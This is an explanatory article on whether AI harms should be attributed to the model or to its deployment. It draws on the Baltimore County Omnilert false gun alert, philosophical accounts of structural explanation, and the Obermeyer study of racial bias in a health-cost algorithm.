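# Whether AI harms should be attributed to model properties or to deployment structures

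## What does it mean to attribute an AI harm to a model or to its deployment?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, investigators can look for the cause in the model or in its deployment. The model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. The deployment is everything around the model: the product that contains it, the institution that uses the product, and the incentives, laws and social conditions under which that institution works. Researchers disagree about which matters more. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), most research on AI safety tries to make models more reliable or better behaved, while engineers who study accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power look at whole organisations. The answer affects what companies test before they release a model, whom an injured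 person can sue and what lawmakers regulate.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos with friends while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The school district had connected its security cameras to Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches images for visible firearms. The software flagged what Allen was holding as a possible gun. About twenty minutes later, police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, reported that one student was handcuffed. But according to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Allen and three friends said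 in a complaint filed in November 2026 that eight officers handcuffed all four boys.

Omnilert employs staff to check what the software flags. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that these staff verified the image and forwarded it to the school district because it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. At 7:17, however, the principal reported the same alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report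 of a suspicious person with a weapon.

In November 2025, The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone can easily overlook a later text cancelling the alert, and the principal noticed it only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person, but it produced no attendance logs. The rule itself was also unclear for a few days, because the district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol and then said that administrators were expected to work directly with the central security office.

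Omnilert and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. This is easier to understand if the technology was intended only to pick out anything that might be a gun and hand it to a person for a decision, which is how Omnilert has described the event, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. But it settles little about whether to attribute the harm to the model or to its deployment, because a detector can work as designed and still be part of a process that ends with a child in handcuffs.

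*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which coded 1,331 incidents involving children, describes this case in a way that does not fit these reports. It lists "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure, but people examined the image at three points: Omnilert's staff wrongly passed it, the district's officials rightly rejected it, and the principal enlarged it and still reported it. The description fits only the last step, from the principal to the precinct, where nobody checked whether the alert was still active. The difference matters for prevention because "no human confirmation" suggests that the school needed a reviewer, when it had several and lacked a reliable way to get their verdict to the armed officers.

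### Model, AI system and deployment structure

The *model* in this case is the network that takes a frame of video and estimates how likely it is to show a gun. According to the lawsuit, the estimate for the image of Allen was 90 percent. A *model property* is a feature the model has across many settings, such as an error rate, a capability or a behavioral disposition. The *AI system* is the model and the software around it, which here consists of the threshold above which an estimate triggers an alert, the text messages and the app. The *deployment structure* is the arrangement in which people use that system, from the design of the product to the society around it.

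Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" much more broadly, to include people, procedures, incentives and political forces. They have good reasons, since they want engineers to take responsibility for all of these. But their definition leaves no way to ask whether a harm came from the system or from its surroundings, so the narrower meaning is better for this question.

The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* uses a system built on it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Omnilert as developer and the school district as deployer in its entry on a later alert in the same county. The roles are less distinct in practice, since Omnilert's monitoring staff, who passed on the picture of Allen, were doing part of the deployer's work.

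The layer of a deployment structure closest to the model is the product settings: who receives an alert, in what form, and how a cancellation appears on the screen. The software is part of the AI system, but how to set it up is a deployment choice. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same product in 2023 and sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. Alert routing cannot explain a literal absence of false positives, because it does not affect how often the software mistakes an object for a gun. Stoddard also described alerts over toy weapons, which the team resolved by calling the parents. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what happens after an alert than about how many alerts are mistaken. It is also limited because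 Charles County is a much smaller district.

The next factor is institutional procedure, which covers who may call the police, whom they must ask first and what a resource officer does after hours. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general observed that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. After 7:17, canceling the alert in the school's own software could no longer stop the police response.

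Incentives and law shape these procedures. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reports that when the district introduced the detector, its head of school safety told legislators that "seconds matter". A missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of somebody's attention, so a school has good reason to prefer a sensitive detector and a quick phone call. The vendor faces legal pressure over both missed guns and false alarms. Matthews reports that a student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun.

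The outermost layer consists of wider social conditions, which here include race, armed police and the fear of school shootings. All four boys are Black, and Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if they had been white. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and ignores a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak because a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether it does. The finding also doesn't answer the grandfather's question, which was about the principal's decision.

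Some figures that look like model properties also depend on the layers. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the software's initial flags, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that then reached the district required a call to police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 warranted police. The students' lawyers read the findings as a false-positive rate above 99 percent, although Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The share of alerts that are false also depends partly on where the detector is used. Guns are so rare in schools that even a detector that seldom errs will produce mostly false alarms there, while the same detector at the gate of a shooting range would produce mostly true ones.

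### Explaining a harm, assigning responsibility and choosing a remedy

Attributing a harm can mean explaining it, holding someone responsible for it, or choosing what to change so that it does not happen again. People easily mix up these meanings. For example, when a company says its product worked as intended, it is partly explaining the harm, but listeners hear a denial of responsibility.

The explanation for the harm at Kenwood depends on which part of it is in question. The software reported a gun when there was none mostly because of the model and the image. Omnilert's spokesperson pointed to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, while the inspector general stressed the position and angle of his hand. The misreading does not fully explain why armed officers came after officials had cancelled the alert, because if everyone had seen the cancellation, the incident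 would have ended at 7:06 despite the same misreading. Explaining the officers' arrival also requires looking at the text messages, the training and the route from principal to precinct. This is close to what philosophers call a structural explanation, which accounts for what happens to a thing by its position in a larger whole that limits what it can do.

The students' own lawyers attribute the harm to both the model and its deployment. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes a software error that "set off a chain of human failures". Jiao and colleagues' method allows only one primary failure per incident, and they chose the model's reliability. Yet they also call the model's error ordinary and trace the severity of the outcome to the escalation procedure. Their rule was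 to code the mechanism closest to the harm, which seems to fit the principal's call better than the model's error.

How much someone contributed to a harm can differ from how much they are to blame for it. The lawsuit accuses Omnilert of negligence, school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, and police of an unlawful stop and search; no court has yet tested these allegations. The principal's call turned a cancelled alert into an armed response, so it explains much of what happened. But the principal may deserve much less of the blame if they had little training and were looking at a screen that hid the cancellation. The officers had no part in the false alert, but they decided how to approach four teenagers and are responsible for that decision whatever the software reported. The police department says they acted appropriately on the information they had. Nobody proposes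 to blame the model itself. If anyone is responsible for its error, it is Omnilert, for what the company built or what it promised.

The proposed changes mostly concern procedures rather than the detector. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. On the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students' lawyers ask that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone. They also want districts to test whether such a product works as advertised before buying it. The focus on procedure is practical because a gun detector that never raises a false alarm is probably unachievable, whereas software and rules can stop police from being sent in response to a cancelled alert.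 Someone can favour these changes and still think that the model's error explains the alert, or that Omnilert owes the students damages.

A procedural remedy also has a limit, because it does not reduce the number of false alerts. On November 7, 2025, two days after a safety meeting for the district's staff, the software reported a possible gun at nearby Parkville High School. Students had to relocate, and police found no threat.

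### What a model-level evaluation can test

A *model-level evaluation* feeds inputs to a model and scores its outputs, without the people and institutions that will use it. Benchmarks and red teaming are the common forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers. For a gun detector, it might contain 10,000 camera frames, some with guns and some without, and the score would reflect how many guns the model misses and how many harmless objects it flags. In red teaming, testers hunt for failures. They might hold phones, umbrellas and crumpled foil bags at hip height in front of a camera at dusk until the model flags one as a gun.

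Red teaming of this kind could well have found the Kenwood error, and the developer could have added pictures of snack bags to the training data. A benchmark would have counted the same error as one false alarm among thousands of frames, and the score would have been the same whether officials later cancelled the alert or police drew their guns. AUC (area under the curve), the measure in the title of *Unsafe at any AUC*, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen picture with a gun a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without one. Its calculation doesn't include the threshold at which a score becomes an alert or who receives the alert. Kroll and colleagues class such measures as tests of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. Some writers go further and deny that safety is a property of models at all.

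A *deployment-level evaluation* studies what happens when people or institutions use the system. At Kenwood, it could have been a drill in which someone sent a false alert one evening, the security office canceled it, and evaluators watched whether anyone still called the precinct. Omnilert could not easily have run that drill before it released the product. The company says it serves more than 600 schools in 50 districts, and each district can decide who gets the alerts and who may call the police. A benchmark result can be used in all of them with almost no extra work, which is a large part of its appeal. If harms like the one at Kenwood come mainly from the model, it is right to demand better scores from the developer before release. But somebody has to test each district's arrangements before the cameras go live if the harms come mainly from deployment, and the developer's scores give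 the district little assurance about those arrangements.

The Nashville shooting is a reason not to drop the model-level tests. According to the complaint, the software did not flag the handgun before the shooting began, and no procedure for handling alerts can help when there is no alert. But the plaintiffs also argue that Omnilert failed to disclose adequately how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon, so even they do not attribute the miss to the model alone. A benchmark of clear, well-lit frames would have revealed none of those limits.

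## What is a structural explanation, and when is it the better one?

Structural explanations are common in the social sciences. A sociologist gives one when she traces the wealth gap between Black and white Americans to housing policy instead of to how much each family saves. Philosophers have tried to say what such explanations have in common, and when they are better than the more familiar ones based on a person's choices, beliefs or talents. Many of their examples are small and domestic, and one of the best known is about an exam.

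### A class graded on a curve

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), imagines teaching a class of fifty and deciding before the final exam that there will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. She gets it because her final is the best in the class, which is a fact about the other forty-nine students' work as well as her own. Writing a good final wasn't enough, since Bob's may have been original and thoughtful too, and he got a B.

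*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) builds on this example. Like Garfinkel, Sally Haslanger treats explanations as answers to questions, and a why-question usually implies a contrast, an alternative to what happened. "Why did Mary get an A?" can mean why she got an A rather than a B, or why she got it rather than Bob. To explain why Mary rather than Barack Obama got the A, it would be enough to say that Obama was not enrolled. A good answer points to a difference between what happened and the contrast, so a thoughtful final may not explain why Mary rather than Bob got the A, because Bob may have written one too.

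The curve limits which outcomes are possible. If each student could get any of the three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰ ways to grade the class, or about 7 × 10²³. The curve allows only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is roughly one in 230 million of them. Garfinkel calls a limit of this kind a structural condition. Explaining Mary's grade means picking out the actual result from the gradings the curve allows, so it doesn't require finding something that went wrong in everybody else's exam. The limit is also a fact about the class, whether or not the person asking knows about it. Haslanger doubts that everyone who asks about Mary's A presupposes the curve, but she thinks a question that takes it into account is better.

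The curve explains why there is exactly one A, and the ranking of the finals explains why Mary has it, so the curve alone does not explain Mary's A either.

### Haslanger's account

Haslanger's own first example is a dog treat. She stuffs it into a hole in a ball and throws the ball for her dog, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain how the treat got there, it is much easier to say that it was in the ball and the ball rolled into the gully than to trace the treat's path through the air and down the slope. The easier explanation also covers more cases, because it would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or with some spin, or if the treat had been beef instead of bacon. If the treat had been part of a loose handful, that fact would explain little, because the treats in a handful do not constrain one another's movements. The ball's shape matters a great deal, since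 a cube would probably not have rolled that far.

To apply this to people, Haslanger separates a position in a structure, or *node*, from the person who occupies it. For example, "the vice president presides over the Senate" is about the office, while "the vice president is cleverer than the last one" is about the person. A structural explanation treats an individual as the occupant of a node, so it applies to anyone else who might have occupied that node.

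On her account, social structures are networks of relations among people and between people and things. Practices such as cooking, owning and employing make up these relations, and each practice combines *schemas* with *resources*. Schemas are the concepts, beliefs and expectations shared within a culture. Resources are whatever people treat as having value, including negative value. Schemas and resources shape each other. People may boil an ear of corn if they see it as food, ship it if they see it as merchandise, or hang it on a wall if they see it as a religious symbol. If corn sells for a good price, farmers have more reason to see it as merchandise and may invest in new varieties.

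Because of this mutual support, one person can seldom change a structure by thinking differently. Someone who cannot get a steamer for idli (South Indian rice cakes), and whose family doesn't eat them, will probably cook pasta. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes compares structures to wagon ruts in a dirt road. Wagons made the ruts, but once the ruts are there it is hard to drive anywhere else.

Haslanger's main example, taken from Susan Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple called Lisa and Larry. They are equally talented, educated and experienced, have equal power in their relationship, and hold no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby. Decent childcare costs more than they can afford, and women in their community earn on average 75 percent of what men earn. Unless the couple have reason to think they are unusual, it makes sense for Larry to keep working full time and for Lisa to cut back,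 and Lisa quits her job. Larry then gains experience and earning power, which give him more power at home. Employers who see many women make Lisa's choice become less willing to trust women with demanding jobs, so the wage gap persists and other couples face the same decision.

Lisa quit because she wanted what was best for her family, but Larry presumably wanted the same thing, so her motive doesn't explain why she quit rather than Larry. It also doesn't explain why she quit rather than sending Lulu to daycare. Explaining those things requires mentioning the wage gap, the price of childcare and the fact that somebody had to stay with the baby. Lisa and Larry could not both quit, just as Mary and Bob could not both get the A.

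Haslanger gives several reasons for preferring the structural answer. It is more stable, because Mona, who had a very different upbringing and has a different personality, may well make the same choice in the same position. It is more useful for intervening, because someone who wants fewer women to leave their jobs will learn more from the price of childcare than from Lisa's feelings about her daughter. It also makes injustice visible. If women earn less because they would rather be with their children, there may be nothing to correct, but if their circumstances make it reasonable to accept a worse position, they may have a legitimate complaint.

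Making injustice visible differs from the other reasons because it is a reason to look for structural explanations, not evidence that any particular one is true. Robert Nozick once joked about "normative sociology, the study of what the causes of problems ought to be". The survey article *Social structural explanation* defends philosophers such as Robin Zheng against the charge of doing this. It argues that what causes what does not depend on anyone's values, though values do affect which of the many causes people choose to emphasize. This seems right, so someone who thinks Lisa quit because of the wage gap still has to show that the gap made a difference to her decision.

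### How a structure can be a cause

It is still unclear how a structure causes anything. Haslanger borrows part of her answer from Fred Dretske, who distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In one of his examples, Clyde stands up when the queen enters the room. Her entrance is the *triggering cause*, which sets the process off and explains why he stood up just then rather than a minute earlier. The *structuring cause* is that he is the queen's subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. This makes her entrance lead to standing, and explains why he stood up rather than clapping or staying in his seat. Haslanger concludes that the two causes need not compete, because they explain different things.

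Lauren Ross's *What is social structural explanation?* (2023) uses another of Dretske's examples, in which a wire connects a switch to either a light or a bell. Flipping the switch explains why the light comes on now, and the wiring explains why a light comes on instead of a bell ringing. Ross agrees with Haslanger that structures explain by constraining people, but she gives two reasons for rejecting the idea that structures explain because people are parts of them.

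Her first objection is that the relation between a whole and its parts is not causal. To test whether one thing causes another, we have to be able to change the first, at least in imagination, and see what happens to the second. But we can't move the ball without moving the treat inside it at the same moment.

Ross's other objection is that everyone is part of many wholes, most of which explain nothing. Her example is Jason, a character from Haslanger's *Social Structure, Narrative and Explanation* (2015). Jason is poor and relies on the first bus of the morning to reach a suburban factory, where his shift starts at 6 a.m. The city cuts the early service to save money, Jason asks for a different shift and cannot get one, and he loses his job. He is also part of a family, a church community and the population of the Earth, but none of these explains why he lost his job.

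Haslanger can reply to this second objection that she never claimed just any whole would do. She excluded the handful of treats because its members don't constrain one another, and Jason's church likewise doesn't limit when he can get to work. But this reply would concede most of Ross's point, since the constraint now explains the outcome and it is hard to see what the part-whole relation adds.

Ross therefore treats the constraint as a cause in the ordinary sense. She uses James Woodward's account, on which X causes Y if, under some background conditions, an intervention that changed X would change Y. Jason wants to work, so he would keep his job if the city restored the bus. The lack of a bus therefore caused him to lose his job, even though no chain of physical events connects it to his dismissal.

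On this view, structure and individual choice are *interacting causes*: the effect of each depends on the state of the other. Ross compares them to the switch and the battery of a flashlight, where the switch controls the bulb only when the battery is in. A television's remote and power button are different, because each can turn the set on without the other. Jason keeps his job only if there is an early bus and he is willing to go to work. Without the bus, his willingness makes no difference. If there were a bus and he stayed at home, his choice would explain why he lost the job.

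The formula is symmetrical, however. An early bus makes no difference to a man who refuses to work, so the interaction alone cannot show that structure explains more than choice does. For this, Ross needs the idea of a *causal constraint*, a cause with four additional features:

- It limits which outcomes are possible. Without a bus, or the money for some other transport, Jason cannot be at the factory by six.
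- People usually think of it as external to the process it limits. The city's timetable is separate from Jason's decisions about going to work.
- It is relatively fixed. Jason can change his mind in a morning, while a city usually takes much longer to change its bus routes.
- It guides the outcome instead of triggering it. The timetable determines where Jason's efforts to get to work can lead.

The fourth feature fits Jason's case a little awkwardly. If we ask why he lost his job this month rather than last month, the answer is that the city has just cut the bus, and the cut looks like a trigger. The timetable looks like a structuring cause only when we ask why getting up early for work now leads to dismissal instead of a day's pay. Whether something counts as an external, fixed constraint also depends on whose behavior we are explaining and over what period. The timetable is a decision for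 the official who draws it up, and Ross accepts that people can change structures over longer periods.

Constraints also vary in strength. Ross calls a constraint *extreme* if it leaves only one possible outcome whatever the person wants, as in Jason's case, and *strong* if it makes some outcomes much easier than others. Someone without a car who lives five miles from the nearest fresh vegetables and close to a fast-food restaurant can still buy the vegetables, but fewer people in that position will. A strong constraint therefore explains differences between groups better than it explains what one person had for dinner. When people have several real options and little pressure toward any of them, Ross thinks individual choice explains more.

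This account works well for bus routes and grocery stores, which somebody could add or remove. It is harder to apply to capitalism or patriarchy. *Social structural explanation* points out that these are features of a whole system, and it may be impossible to change them while leaving everything else alone. Daniel Malinsky has proposed treating claims about them as claims about many causal relationships at once, but this makes them much harder to test than a claim about a bus route. Ross confines her analysis to resources and material conditions, and leaves the question of whether it extends to norms for later work.

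### Do structures act only through people's minds?

Individualists hold that explanations of what people do must ultimately refer to psychology. In a 1992 paper, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe why individualists distrust structural explanations. Individualists find it hard to see how a structure could affect people except through their minds, and in that case the structural explanation would really be a psychological one. Clyde, for example, would not have stood up if he had never heard of the etiquette or had failed to notice the queen.

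Haslanger replies that a constraint can determine which options people have, regardless of what they think, without triggering anything. This reply is strongest for resources. If Jason doesn't know that the city has cut his bus, he will wait at the stop and still miss his shift. The individualist has a better case with norms, since etiquette affects only people who know about it. Even then, Clyde's beliefs don't explain why so many of the queen's other subjects share them.

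A structure can also work entirely through people's minds and still deserve most of the attention. *Social structural explanation* gives the example of a slate that falls from a roof and makes a pedestrian jump, which causes a car accident. The pedestrian's fright was part of the causal chain, but most people would name the slate as the cause. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that segregated neighborhoods produce racial stigma, which helps keep them segregated. The analogy is imperfect because prejudiced people help shape their neighborhoods, whereas a frightened pedestrian has no effect on the roof.

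Jackson and Pettit offer a way to explain an outcome by structure without describing anyone's psychology. Suppose someone heats a closed flask of water until it boils and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass in the right place, but if it had missed, another would almost certainly have done the same. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling *programs for* the cracking, because it more or less ensures that some molecule will break the glass. A structure can similarly make an outcome likely even when people's states of mind differ. Jessica Trounstine's work on American land-use rules gives an example. White homeowners who resent Black people and white homeowners who don't may support the same restrictive zoning, because they all want stable property values and good schools. The restrictions price out people of color in either case.

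The flask is an imperfect model for social structures. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* stresses that a rise in temperature is the same thing as the molecules moving faster, described more abstractly. A bus timetable, by contrast, is not an abstract description of Jason's state of mind. Program explanation shows why we can often ignore the psychological details, but Ross's account is clearer about what the structure contributes.

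### How large a structure?

Some critics accept structural explanation but object to the size of the structures. Rachel Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, grants that Lisa's circumstances explain her decision better than her preferences do. But Haslanger explains the decision by the position of wives and mothers in a whole system of family and work, and Sterken thinks much more local facts are enough: Lisa's employer pays her 75 percent, her family cannot live on that, and there is no suitable childcare nearby.

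Sterken argues that the broader facts are often irrelevant. Lisa was the one to quit because she had the lower salary, and being a woman does not entail having the lower salary. Citing her gender therefore gives more information than is needed to answer the question. Sterken adds that Lisa presumably would not have quit if she had had a better job. But Sterken uses "deep structure" to mean a structure that would still be there if circumstances had been slightly different, so an explanation that relies on one seems to imply that Lisa would have quit anyway. Such an explanation also has a practical drawback, because Lisa needs help that suits her own situation, and society-wide changes are slow and might not reach her.

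The argument about the better job works against an explanation that mentions only the deep structure, but not against one on which that structure makes bad jobs more likely for women, since this allows exceptions. The argument about relevance depends on a small change to the example. In Haslanger's version, 75 percent is the average for women in the community, and the couple use it to guess how their careers will go. Sterken treats it as Lisa's own wage. If the couple are relying on the average, Lisa's gender is what makes the lower figure apply to her. If they are comparing their own wages, Sterken is right that gender isn't part of the explanation of this one decision.

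Gender becomes relevant again when someone asks why the woman earns less in so many couples. *Social structural explanation* suggests treating broad structures as generalizations about what many local ones have in common, which would let both sides keep most of what they want. In *Social Explanation*, her reply to Sterken and other critics, Haslanger (2019) says that the relevance of structure depends on the questions people ask and the interventions they are considering. A friend helping Lisa find childcare this month needs to know about her town and her employer, while a legislator drafting a parental leave law needs to know what Lisa's situation shares with thousands of others.

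### Implicit bias or structure?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about implicit bias, the automatic associations that influence people's judgments without their noticing. Haslanger describes a standard story about inequality in which an employer called Greg turns down Kwame and Kathy, who are better qualified, and hires Eric because he is a white man. In a newer version, Greg's racism and sexism are unconscious. If enough employers, schools and banks behave like Greg, inequality becomes widespread.

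Haslanger doesn't deny that this happens, but she thinks both stories leave out most of what matters. She offers several cases, including Jason's, in which nobody needs to be biased. In another, Lisa and Larry work for the same company at the same salary and want to share the parenting equally, but the company gives paid leave only to mothers. Lisa takes the leave, becomes the main caregiver and later chooses more flexible hours, and ten years later Larry earns significantly more than she does. In a third case, a white teacher applies a fair rule and sends a Black student, Rashaan, out of class for interrupting. His friends have seen many unfair punishments and reasonably take this for another, so they stop trusting the teacher and do badly in the course. Haslanger concludes that implicit bias deserves "only a small space" in social criticism.

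Her cases show that inequality can arise without bias, but because she made them up, they can't show how much of it does. There could still be a great many people like Greg. According to *Social structural explanation*, Alex Madva has warned of a related mistake, in which theorists group many different disparities into one pattern and are then tempted to look for a single cause.

Zheng, in *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, largely accepts Haslanger's point about explanation. She defends paying attention to individuals mainly on moral and practical grounds. Even if structures are the problem, people have to change them, and an organizer can only ask particular people to come to a meeting. Zheng separates *attributability*, where someone answers for an action because it expresses their own agency, from *accountability*, where someone takes on a share of the work of repair whether or not they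 were at fault. She draws the idea of accountability partly from Iris Marion Young. So even when a structure explains an injustice, individuals aren't excused from doing something about it.

Zheng also questions the line between bias and structure. She borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of *habitus*, the habits of perception and reaction that people absorb from their society. If implicit biases belong to the habitus, they are small structures inside people's heads that match the larger ones outside. Haslanger's own theory is close to this, since people internalize the schemas that help make up her structures. So the dispute is partly about what to call a structure and partly about which changes would reduce inequality most. Settling the second question would require comparing, for example, employers who hide applicants' names with employers who give fathers paid leave.

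### When the two kinds of explanation compete

Structural and individual explanations often answer different questions. Lisa's decision explains why she left her job when she did. The wage gap and the price of childcare explain why quitting was her most reasonable option, and why so many women in her position do the same. Both explanations can be true, and a full explanation includes both.

The two kinds of explanation compete when they address the same contrast and disagree about what would have changed the outcome. Suppose the question is why women earn less than men on average, rather than the same. If the main reason is that more women than men prefer to be at home with their children, cheap childcare and equal hourly pay would leave much of the difference in place. If the main reason is the position Lisa and Larry were in, those changes would shrink it a great deal. Both could also contribute,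 and we can't work out the proportions by philosophical argument.

They can also compete over a single case, because a structural explanation may be true of a group but false of one of its members. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* gives the hypothetical case of Jill, a mother who is so angry about low pay forcing women out of work that she plans to return to her job after giving birth. Then she develops a heart condition and cannot return. Low pay may well be why many mothers stay at home, but it isn't why Jill does, because she would be at home whatever her employer paid.

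## Does structural explanation carry over from people to AI models?

Smart and Kasirzadeh, two Google researchers, argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) that these accounts of structural explanation also apply to AI models. That isn't obvious, because the structures around Mary, Lisa and Jason affect whether they can get what they want, and a model that scores patients or job applicants doesn't want anything.

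### The proposal

Smart and Kasirzadeh start from interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. A local explanation covers a single output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an extra $5,000 of income would have got the loan approved. A global explanation describes average behavior, such as how a model's predicted house prices rise with the size of the house. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a network for the parts that perform a particular computation. None of these methods looks beyond the model, its inputs and its outputs. Smart and Kasirzadeh want to add "socio-structural" explanations, which cite the social conditions behind a model's data, design and use. They think the main constraints on a model's behavior may lie outside the model in some socially important applications.

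Their idea of structure comes from Young, who described rules, routines, resources and physical things (such as roads) as channels that both enable and limit what people do. They also use Garfinkel's example of a graded class and Haslanger's idea of explaining an outcome by a position in a structure.

They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary hiring model that keeps recommending men for executive jobs. A standard interpretability method shows that one man's ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2. Auditors then find that 85 percent of the executives in the training data were men and that the model deducts 0.1 per year for long career gaps. Forty percent of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 percent of the men, whose gaps average one year. The average deduction is therefore about 0.1 across all women and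 0.01 across all men. The socio-structural explanation is that women are expected to do most of the childcare, and the model turns the resulting gaps into lower scores.

Smart and Kasirzadeh list four remedies that this explanation makes possible. The company could cap the credit for continuous experience, add a feature that rewards varied careers, or add 500 profiles of successful executives with career gaps to the training data. It could also have a person review any candidate who ranks lower mainly because of a gap. The first three change the model and the last changes the hiring procedure, but none changes who looks after children. So although the explanation is about society, the remedies are mostly changes to the model. The same is true of their main real case.

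### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

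The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. If their risk was above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was the algorithm's *label*, the machine-learning term for the quantity a model learns to predict, and hospitals used it as a stand-in for need.

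The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anemia were more severe. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how much care Black patients needed.

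Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce care. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

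To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance, so its result is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent under one that predicted chronic conditions.

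The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

### A social cause and a technical remedy

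Smart and Kasirzadeh explain the algorithm's bias by the longstanding racial inequities of the health system around it. A simpler explanation is that its designers chose to predict cost. Both explanations are correct, and the two causes interact. Cost would have been a much fairer measure of need if the health system had spent the same on equally sick patients, and the spending gap would have mattered much less if the designers had chosen to predict illness.

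This makes it risky to infer the remedy from the explanation. Ross (2023) wrote in a London School of Economics blog post that when social structures are the main cause of an outcome, we need to change those structures, rather than individuals and their choices, to make things better. But in the health case, the quickest way to make the scores fairer was to change a choice the designers had made. The manufacturer could do this with data it already had, whereas researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. This doesn't undermine Ross's account of explanation, which counts both the design choice and the spending gap as causes. But choosing what to change also depends on who can change it, how soon and at what cost.

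The trouble came from treating a forecast of spending as a measure of illness, so it is also misleading to say that the bias was simply in the model. An insurer that used the same scores to plan its budget would have had accurate forecasts for both groups. Smart and Kasirzadeh write that the algorithm "interprets" lower costs as lower needs, but people made that step, both in designing the product and in using it.

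Optum, which sold the algorithm, also pointed to how customers used it. As Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. The hospital's records give this defense little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. The doctors had extra information about their patients but corrected only a small part of the bias.

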